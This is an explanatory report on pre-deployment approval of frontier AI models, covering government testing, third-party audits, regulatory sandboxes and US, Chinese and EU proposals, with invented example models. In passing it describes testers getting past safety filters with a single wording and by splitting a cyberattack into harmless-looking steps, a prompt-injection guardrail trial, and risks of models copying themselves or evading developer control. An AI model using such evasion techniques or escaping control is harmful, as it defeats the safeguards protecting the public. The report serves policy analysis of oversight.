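# Sandbox testing and third-party audits in the pre-deployment approval of AI models

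## What pre-deployment approval is, and what tests and audits add to it

Pre-deployment approval is a form of regulation in which a developer may not release an artificial intelligence (AI) model until a public authority has examined evidence about it and given permission. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Supporters want the decision to come before release because some harms are hard to undo. For example, a company cannot recall model files that people have already downloaded or make a user forget instructions for a weapon. The authority would rely mainly on tests of the model that it runs or supervises itself, and on reports by independent auditors about the model and its developer.

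### Required tests and the power to refuse

Pre-deployment approval of AI models is usually compared with the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. In *An FDA for AI?*, two Harvard researchers, Carpenter and Ezell (2024), call the core of that system approval regulation. A regulator requires a firm to test its product before the firm takes a further step, usually selling it, and uses the test data to decide whether to allow that step.

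Pre-deployment approval of this kind needs both tests and the power to refuse a release. An authority that can refuse entry but requires no experiments is running an ordinary licensing scheme, in which a firm fills in a form and pays a fee. If the authority requires tests but cannot refuse a release, developers have only a duty to disclose. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, created such a duty. Developers of certain large models had to report test results to the government, but the reporting rule gave officials no power to block a release.

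Combining required experiments with an approval decision changes how firms behave. Carpenter and Ezell write that a regulator can dictate how a firm tests only because the firm needs the results to win approval. The regulator also tends to set a higher standard than the firm would, so the firm runs more experiments. A firm with more products coming has an added reason to behave well, because the same officials will judge those too. On this account, most of the cost comes from the experiments and very little from the decision.

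Under liability law, a court can make a developer pay after someone has been harmed. That prospect may make the developer careful, but no official reviews the product before release. Recalls, fines and orders to suspend a service also come after release. These measures can coexist with approval. The FDA, for example, approves drugs before they are sold, but it also inspects factories, collects reports of side effects and can withdraw a drug it has approved.

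### From application to monitoring

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a paper by a London research institute, divides the FDA's process into five steps, from early development to monitoring after sale. An AI version could run in seven. Suppose that a developer called Marlow wants to release a model called Curlew, both as a chat product and through a programming interface on which other companies can build. (Company, model and figures are invented.)

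Marlow begins by submitting an application that describes how it trained Curlew, what the model is for, which dangers its staff looked for and what safeguards they added. The application's central claim is that Curlew, with its filters on, gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Marlow carries the burden of proof, as a drug company does. This step produces a fixed version of the model and a set of claims that others can check.

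Before testing starts, Marlow and the regulator agree on what the testers will measure and which results would count against release. Drug regulators call such targets endpoints, and setting them in advance stops a firm from choosing its measure after seeing the data. Government testers then run Curlew on isolated computers. It correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about hazardous laboratory work with its filters off, and two with them on. Specialists spend a fortnight attacking the filters and find one wording that gets past them. Their report records the scores, the methods and how hard they tried.

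Meanwhile, an audit firm goes to Marlow's offices, interviews staff and reads the logs. It confirms that the version being tested is the one Marlow plans to release, but also finds that the filters run only on the chat product and that requests through the programming interface bypass them. The government testers could not see this because Marlow had given them a copy with the filters attached. The firm reports what it examined, the criteria it used and what it concluded.

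In the review, the regulator's staff compare the application, the test report and the audit, and ask Marlow for whatever is missing. At this stage, the FDA can consult an advisory committee that includes scientists and sometimes representatives of patients, consumers and industry. The review ends with a written judgement of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

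The regulator then decides whether to approve the release, refuse it or ask for more evidence. Here it approves the chat product and refuses the programming interface until the filters cover it. As conditions of approval, Marlow must close the gap that the specialists found, keep the filters running and report any substantial change to the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a more flexible arrangement for medical software. A developer can agree a plan of future changes with the FDA and then make them without a new approval, as long as the product's use stays the same.

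Monitoring lasts as long as the product is on the market. Marlow reports incidents, and the regulator inspects records and can suspend the approval if Curlew turns out to be more dangerous than the evidence suggested. Companies can easily neglect the commitments they make at approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

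### Sandboxes, audits and certificates

"Sandbox" has two meanings, and proposals do not always make clear which they mean. In computing, a sandbox is a test environment, isolated so that software can run without affecting anything outside it. Testers might put Curlew on a network with no internet connection and ask it to break into an imitation company. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a firm tries out a product with members of the public, for a limited time and on agreed terms. Marlow might offer Curlew to 5,000 customers of one bank for six months while the regulator watches. The Ada Lovelace Institute means this second kind when it proposes small-scale deployment in real but controlled conditions, which it likens to a clinical trial.

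The terms for checking are used just as loosely. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, such as the 100 laboratory questions. An audit compares claims or practices with stated criteria and ends in a conclusion. It may draw on evaluations, but it can also cover matters that testing the model can't reveal, such as who has the password to the server. Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Marlow could hold a certificate for its information security and still be refused permission to release Curlew. Accreditation is an authority's recognition that an audit firm is competent to do a given kind of audit, and an accredited firm may still find that a developer has failed.

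Writers do not all distinguish audits from evaluations in the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses "technical audit" for a narrow test of one hypothesis about a system, such as whether it performs worse for some groups of users. This report would call that an evaluation. It is safer to ask what the auditor would do than to rely on the label.

Other terms describe who does the checking. When Marlow tests its own model, the assessment is first-party. When the regulator tests the model to make its own decision, the assessment is second-party, because the regulator both does the work and relies on the result. A third-party assessment comes from someone independent of both.

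### Why a regulator would want both

The developer knows far more about its model than anyone else. It chose the training data, watched the model's abilities emerge and has unpublished test results. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the release of ChatGPT, which caught governments off guard, as an example of how little officials could see. Drug companies also know more than their regulator, but Carpenter and Ezell argue that the gap is easier to manage there, because a clinical trial is hard to hide and the FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. AI developers can test in private, document the tests poorly and withhold what they regard as trade secrets. A regulator that read only the application would therefore be relying on evidence the developer had selected.

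The government's own tests are a partial remedy, and in some subjects it can test a model better than the company or private auditors can. Judging whether an answer about a pathogen or a nuclear device would help an attacker can require classified knowledge, which company staff and private auditors usually may not see. Government scientists can ask the question and judge the answer without telling Marlow why it matters.

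Tests of the model do not cover the company itself, as the gap in Curlew's filters showed. An auditor with access to staff and records can find out whether the safeguards described in the application exist, whether the security team follows its own rules and whether managers overrode an internal warning. The auditor could in principle do this at several companies and learn what good practice looks like.

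How much weight the auditor's view should carry is less clear. The FDA judges the highest-risk medical devices itself and uses accredited outside reviewers for some lower-risk ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argues that an AI regulator should examine the critical safety evidence directly, with third parties in support. It worries about private auditors' profit motive, which matters more in a field where safety standards are unsettled and assessments depend heavily on the examiner's judgement.

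### From drugs and aircraft to AI

Approval regimes have tended to grow out of disasters. The Ada Lovelace Institute recounts that a US law of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from interstate trade but did not require review before sale. In 1937, a medicine made with an untested, toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required review before marketing. A 1962 amendment, passed after the thalidomide scandal, required substantial evidence that a drug works, in addition to evidence that it is safe. Aviation also requires prior approval, since a new type of airliner needs a certificate from the regulator before it can carry passengers.

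Proposals for an "FDA for AI" go back to at least 2017, according to the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three concrete reforms, and Altman proposed three (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). A new agency would license work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, for instance on whether they can copy themselves and escape into the wild. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would carry out audits.

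At the same hearing, the scientist Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-style safety review before wide release and an agency able to recall products later. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Altman meant his licensing scheme for much more powerful future models and did not think those of 2023 needed it.

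Two papers from later that year added detail to the design. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, treated licensing as one option for enforcing safety standards and proposed outside scrutiny of models before deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, went further and recommended requiring approval just before a model becomes widely available. Developers would have to submit third-party audits along with their own audits, attack exercises and sandbox tests. Because there was no agreed standard for passing, the institute suggested starting with disclosure and exploratory evidence and adding fixed thresholds later.

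Pre-deployment approval soon drew objections. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by the AI Now Institute, called licensing a recipe for technological stagnation. The institute itself warns that approval could become mere box-ticking or fall under the industry's influence. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works partly because a molecule is well defined and its dangers are mostly familiar, and it was not clear to them that either is true of a frontier model.

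### China's security assessment

China already has something like pre-deployment approval. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The provider does the testing itself. Under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, the provider is to submit the assessment report when it files.

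A national standard has since replaced that document as the reference for filing. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breach of copyright and invasion of privacy. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that the model should answer, the latter on subjects such as Chinese history, beliefs and health. The last group detects models that stay safe by refusing everything. A provider may not train on a source if more than 5 percent of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

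These tests assess content. None of the 31 categories covers how much a model could help a skilled attacker or whether it would act against its operator's instructions, both central concerns in Western proposals for frontier models.

Whether the procedure counts as approval depends on what officials do with the report. The Chinese central government's text gives them no express power to reject a filing. It requires a permit only where another law does, and it allows officials to suspend a service that breaks the rules. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* includes two scholars' accounts of the process. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now merely register with local offices. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators in practice withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which is effectively a power to refuse.

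The two may partly be describing different products. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, distinguishes full filing from a lighter local registration for applications that use an already filed model. By 31 October 2026, there were 1,245 filings and 955 registrations in total. If Sheehan is right, a company launching a public chatbot on its own new model needs approval in practice, while one building on another company's filed model mostly has to complete paperwork. The notice counts only completed cases, so it doesn't show how often officials hold a service back.

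### The position in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom required pre-deployment approval. US government testing of unreleased models remained voluntary after an executive order of June 2026, although Compliance Week, a trade publication, notes that official requests can change a release date without any legal mandate. Illinois had passed a law requiring third-party audits, but none were due yet. UK law did not require developers to have frontier models tested before release.

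## How test and audit findings become a decision

A test score or audit report can stop a release only if someone has the legal power to act on it. US proposals from 2025 and 2026 give that power to different people and in very different amounts. Under some, a bad finding can lead to a suspension or a lawsuit, while others let the developer release the model once it has published the finding.

### How a veto produces evidence

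The power to refuse a release affects how much evidence developers gather. Suppose that Marlow, the invented developer of Curlew, thinks its next model has a 90 percent chance of being safe and would release it at 80 percent. Marlow has little reason to pay for another test. If a regulator can refuse the release and insists on 95 percent, Marlow needs more evidence. A test that a safe model always passes and an unsafe model passes 40 percent of the time could provide it. A pass would raise the chance of safety to about 96 percent (0.90 divided by the sum of 0.90 and 0.10 × 0.40), so Marlow now has a reason to run the test.

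Carpenter and Ezell draw on mathematical models of drug approval that work this way. In those models, the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, but the regulator sees every experiment. If the regulator didn't see them all, the evidence would lose most of its value. If Marlow could run the same test five times in private and submit only a pass, an unsafe model would pass at least once 92 percent of the time. A pass would then leave the regulator only about 91 percent confident that the model was safe, barely more than before.

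Approval also requires officials to identify the product, measure its risks, monitor firms and punish those that break the rules. Medicines meet these conditions fairly well. A molecule stays the same from one patient to the next. Doctors have long known that drugs can damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage. Selling an unapproved medicine widely is difficult because insurers usually pay only for listed products from recognised providers.

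### Where frontier AI fits badly

An AI model is harder to define than a molecule because developers and their customers can retrain it on new data or connect it to software that lets it act for longer. Either change can make it more dangerous. Officials must then decide whether the changed model is a new product, and whether an incident involving one version is evidence about another.

Two U.S. bills define the models they cover differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) instead covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public health. Officials can check a model's training computation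 before anyone tests it, but a model below the threshold could also be dangerous. Warner's definition addresses the danger more directly, but someone may have to test a model to determine whether the testing requirement applies to it.

Measuring the risk is harder still. Experts can describe some AI harms but cannot give them a probability. There may be other harms that no one has thought of, and people design attack exercises on AI models around the disasters they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare these exercises with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

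Officials also monitor AI companies much less closely than banks. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of indicators every quarter. A stolen AI model can do harm before its release, and a developer might move to a country with weaker rules.

Some of these conditions are more favourable than they first appear. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice and report it. There are also few developers to watch. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories.

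Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They think the largest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic harm, and that lighter regulation could help officials learn. They also do not assume that countries will compete to have the weakest rules, because Europe once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States and later moved towards the American standard. Learning gradually is risky, however, because the worst accident could happen before the rules are ready.

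### Mandatory tests without a pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) on request. No one could deploy such a model without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

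The bill contains no score that a model must reach and no step at which an official approves it, although press reports called it an approval scheme. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks its testers found and recommend ways to contain them. A developer could release the model even after an alarming report, because it would still have taken part in the testing. The bill does not expressly require the testers to finish before the release.

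The bill therefore lets officials block a model if its developer refuses to cooperate, but not because the model is dangerous. It creates no appeal procedure, and officials would make no adverse safety decision for a developer to appeal. Disputes would more likely be about whether a developer had given the department everything it needed. The results would mainly benefit Congress, because the energy secretary would have to use them to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing, within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

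OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026, is more explicit about leaving the decision to the developer. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. OpenAI argues that a young institution should take on new duties gradually, and it does not want a single gatekeeper.

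Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team tests a system by attacking it). Khan writes that bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits might be enough for most risks, and the design avoids giving one government office the power to block releases. The design is weak against catastrophes, since no lawsuit can undo a biological attack. This objection seems right to the extent that a developer would release a model despite a warning. A company that fears for its reputation might hold the model back, but the blueprint leaves that decision to the company.

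Other proposals also separate the duty to be tested from the power to refuse approval. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes Warner's July bill, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. Warner later proposed a separate AI Safety Board.

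Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body whose tests would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. Lehane (2026) welcomed Hassabis's ideas on OpenAI's behalf in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Even if the tests were mandatory, stopping a model that did badly would require a further power.

### Powers to stop a model

Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework also published in June, accepts that there should be some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. It sets out options for doing so. A government agency would read the developer's published risk reports and the reports of independent evaluators, and look for any of four violations:

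1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Legislators could require the agency to sue for these remedies, with temporary measures available in an emergency. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so that it could act only on the four violations. Developers could challenge a remedy through a fast judicial review.

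Khan reads the framework as letting officials stop or reverse a release if the model did badly in its tests. The strongest version would give them that power, but legislators could choose a much weaker one. Even the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", so the framework does not clearly require an evaluator to examine every new model before its release.

In October 2026, Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes its main terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report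 it within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

Critics called the proposal autocratic and said it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The numbers refer to the size of a disaster that officials foresee, so officials would not have to wait for anyone to die. The FRONTIER Act had used the same two figures in July, so they did not originate in October. The word "imminent" may restrict officials more than the numbers do, because a model could make large cyberattacks steadily more likely over a year without any particular attack being close.

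The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model without first getting a judge's permission. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary would have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

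The developer could demand a fast hearing, then take the case to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

Licensed evaluators would feed into this process but apply a different standard, judging whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. A model could therefore fail the evaluators' standard without being dangerous enough for an emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, similarly objects that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events. Three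 of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report need not involve any harm. A November 2026 revision of the bill also provides for corrective orders.

Senate leaders have discussed a power closer to a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed over who should run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that any committee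 vote would have to wait until after the November elections.

### The European Union's two tracks

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems with particular high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called a conformity assessment. For most of these uses, providers do the assessment themselves, and no official decides whether the system may go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell therefore cite the procedure as an alternative to drug-style approval for regulating market entry.

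In the EU, even the most capable general-purpose models need no approval before release, though their developers may have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and evaluate the model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. Developers that do not comply face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can contest a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

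After a model's release, the Commission thus has some of the powers of an approval regulator, but it lacks the leverage over testing that Carpenter and Ezell attribute to a veto before release.

### One model under three rules

Suppose Marlow's next model, Plover, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. (The model and figures are again invented.) Government testers ask it to break into an imitation power company on an isolated network. They leave its filters on but split the job into harmless-looking steps, and Plover succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts. The testers report a serious cyber risk. An independent auditor then examines all of Marlow's safeguards, including a team that watches customers' accounts for misuse. The auditor stages 60 attacks through ordinary accounts, and the team catches 57 of them. The auditor concludes that the safeguards are adequate.

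Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would report its finding and might recommend that Marlow delay access for new customers. Marlow could still release Plover the next morning, but it would have to publish CAISI's finding and explain its response, presumably quoting the auditor. If an attacker later used Plover against a real power company, a court might hold Marlow liable, and CAISI's warning would weaken Marlow's defense.

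The result under Anthropic's framework depends on which restraints legislators choose. Suppose they let the agency act only on the four violations. Marlow has published its reports, the auditor is qualified, and neither has found a significant risk of catastrophe, so the government's test alone would give the agency no grounds to act. The agency could argue in court that the auditor lacked the time or access to try the split attack, which would be the third violation. Anthropic also suggests that a government body could eventually do the independent evaluator's job. If the law counted the government testers as the evaluator, their finding could itself be a violation, which would give the agency grounds to act.

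Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the auditor's favourable opinion would not bind the commerce secretary, who could rely on the government test. The secretary could use the emergency power to suspend the release for 45 days, but only if they found that Plover posed a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Four successes against an imitation company might support that finding if real power companies had the same weaknesses. If the secretary suspended the release, Marlow would bring the auditor's report to the hearing.

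### Which finding should count for more

OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework contain no rule for reconciling the findings of a government test with those of an independent audit. Automatically giving one priority would ignore what each set of examiners was able to observe.

The government testers and the auditor reached conflicting conclusions about Plover, but both could be right about what they examined. The government testers worked on an isolated network where nobody was watching customer accounts. The auditor had the account team in place but never tried splitting an attack into steps. A sensible next step is to run the split attack against the full set of safeguards. If the account team catches it, the government's finding is still evidence of what Plover can do, but weaker evidence of risk to the public. If the team misses it, the auditor's conclusion no longer holds.

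When there is no time for another test, a successful attack is usually stronger evidence than a failed search for one, because a single success disproves a claim that the safeguards stop every attack. A weaker claim, such as that they stop most attacks before any damage occurs, could still be true. The regulator therefore needs to know exactly what Marlow claimed and whether both examiners had the version that Marlow plans to release.

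The severity of an imagined disaster shouldn't determine the decision either. Carpenter and Ezell warn against imposing the strictest available measure merely because an exercise can produce a horrifying result. They want officials to consider how people would respond to the danger. For Plover, this includes how quickly a power company could detect the intrusion and restore supply. The FRONTIER Act's standard for evaluators similarly compares the size and probability of a catastrophe with those of the benefits. For a new kind of attack, however, an evaluator may have no good basis for estimating either probability.

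### Burden of proof and published reasons

When the evidence remains unclear, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Under drug-style approval, Marlow would have to show that Plover is safe enough, and an unresolved conflict between the test and the audit would be a reason to wait. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the commerce secretary would have to justify the suspension, so the same conflict would favour Marlow. If an agency had to sue under Anthropic's framework, it would ordinarily have to prove the violation.

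There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model and can run more tests. If officials have to prove that the model is dangerous, the developer may benefit from not investigating possible dangers. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by giving licensed evaluators access to unredacted records, but the secretary would still depend on what those evaluators looked for.

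The argument for putting the burden of proof on the government is that it would limit abuse of power. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless in every use, so if developers had to prove safety, an official with a grudge against a company could always ask for one more test. Legislators could divide the burden by requiring the developer to show that it had completed the agreed tests and disclosed all the results. To refuse approval after that, the regulator would have to explain why the remaining danger justified it.

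Such an explanation is little use if the developer and the courts cannot read it. The FRONTIER Act would require each emergency order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, with a copy sent to Congress. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would publish CAISI's findings. Anthropic would have independent evaluators publish reviews of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its main claims. S. 2938 guarantees a formal report only to participating companies, and much of the underlying testing would be classified.

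Voluntary testing can raise the same problem. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing and preclearance, according to a law firm's briefing, Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Two months later, Sen. Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration used opaque standards to judge models' national security risks. The Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) also called the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard. These criticisms come from political opponents, but a developer can hardly prepare evidence to meet a standard it does not know.

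Full publication could help attackers. If a report on Plover described the split attack step by step, they could follow it. Khan suggests that developers publish a redacted version of their own reports and give a regulator the complete version in confidence, so that the regulator can check whether the redactions were justified. The same arrangement could work for a decision on Plover. The public would learn that the model broke into an imitation power company despite its filters, and a judge could read the full account of the attack.

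## Regulatory sandboxes: supervised trials before market entry

The officials and auditors who examined Plover had to simulate its use. A regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries out its product under supervision, can supply evidence from real use before general sale. The EU AI Act requires every member state to offer one, but completing it does not authorise a firm to sell its product.

### How an EU sandbox runs

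Suppose that Tern, a fictional small company, has built a tool that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. Tern applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox. The European Commission adopted common admission rules in November 2026, and Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the recitals that explain them. Officials consider whether the project raises an unsettled legal question, how much the rest of the industry could learn from it, how new the system is and whether it serves the public interest. These criteria favour projects that officials can learn from, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones. Officials can also limit admissions to the number of projects they can supervise. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to cover the authority's costs. If officials reject Tern's application, it can appeal.

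The rest of the process follows Article 57 of the Act, as amended (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Tern and the authority agree on a sandbox plan covering the aims, methods, timetable and safeguards. The plan might let two employers use the tool on 400 applications over four months, with a recruiter also reading every application. Officials advise Tern throughout. The data protection authority helps supervise because job applications contain personal data.

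If the tool ranked women below equally qualified men, Tern would have to correct the problem. If no effective correction is possible, officials can suspend the test or Tern's participation, temporarily or permanently. They must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

### Which rules still apply

Some sandboxes suspend legal requirements. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed a non-binding recommendation on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The principles allow temporary exemptions from specific rules. However, *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) points out that the AI Act's own sandboxes cannot relax the law's requirements, which may put firms off.

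Article 59 of the EU AI Act lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the new system serves certain public interests, such as health. One condition, which WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging, is that the processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. A hospital could therefore train a diagnostic tool on old patient records, but it could not use the results to change those patients' treatment.

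Tern's main legal benefit is protection from fines. If it keeps to the plan and follows official guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaching the AI Act. The protection covers another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. Tern remains liable for damage, so an applicant who suffered discrimination could still sue. The protection probably improves the evidence, because a firm that expected a fine for every defect would have a reason to hide them from its supervisors.

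### The exit report

When the trial ends, the authority writes an exit report on what Tern did, the results and the lessons. Tern can also request written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It can use both documents in the conformity assessment that it must complete before selling the tool. Under Article 57, market surveillance authorities (which police products on sale) and notified bodies (which governments authorise to assess products) must take the documents "positively into account" with a view to speeding up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

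According to the November recitals, leaving a sandbox neither authorises a sale nor creates a presumption that the system complies with the Act. A notified body might accept a well-documented test without repeating it, but it would still have to reach its own conclusion.

The Act contains no matching instruction about an unfavourable report. The authority can publish Tern's exit report only if Tern agrees, and the Commission also needs Tern's agreement to see it. Each authority must publish at least a summary of its annual report on incidents and lessons across its sandbox, but a firm can keep its own poor results from the public. This would be a serious weakness for an approval regulator, because a developer could submit its good trials and withhold the others. The regulator would need to receive every exit report automatically.

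### Real-world tests outside a sandbox

Tern could also try its tool on real applicants without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60, it would send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and register the test. The authority has to approve the plan, but The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* notes that the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law requires an express decision. The test may last six months and may be extended by six more.

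The Act fixes the protections for people in these tests. Tern would normally need applicants' informed consent, which Article 61 governs, and applicants could withdraw at any time without giving a reason. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions. In a sandbox, officials and the firm agree suitable safeguards for each trial. A firm that tests outside a sandbox gets neither an exit report nor the sandbox's protection from fines.

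In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. It also allowed member states to create separate testing schemes for AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft.

### What running programmes have produced

The same regulation postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to 2 August 2027. A country can meet the requirement by sharing a sandbox with others. In August 2025, a year before the original deadline, only Spain had a sandbox running and sixteen member states had announced no plans, according to figures from the European Parliament's research service cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026).

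Spain's programme has admitted 12 high-risk systems. Its main public result is a set of guidelines on complying with the Act, published in December 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The guidelines help companies that never entered the sandbox, but they are not evidence that any of the 12 systems is safe.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has published more about individual products. Its AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, accepted four of 36 applicants for a pilot that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The second phase, described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), ran for the following year and accepted seven of 51 applicants. Three of the seven companies tested their products for about five months. The other four took part only in workshops, where experts discussed how the rules should apply to them.

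The companies used past or synthetic data and kept the products away from decisions about patients, so the tests were more modest than the programme's "real-world" label suggests. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies also carried out all the tests and analysis themselves, although the regulator advised on the methods. An approval regulator would therefore have to treat the results as the developers' own evidence.

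One of the products, TORTUS, listens to medical consultations and drafts notes. Its developer tested a guardrail meant to stop people from manipulating the system with hidden or misleading instructions. The guardrail made the system significantly less likely to go beyond note-taking in a virtual environment, but it had no significant effect in real use because nobody was trying to manipulate the system. A second safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings.

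The developer also found material outside the product's intended purpose in about 39 percent of real-world notes without guardrails and 20 percent with them. The anti-manipulation guardrail performed poorly elsewhere, so it is unclear how much it contributed to that fall. Even 20 percent is a lot for a product whose legal classification depends on its intended purpose. A note-taker that starts suggesting diagnoses may need much stronger evidence than one that only transcribes.

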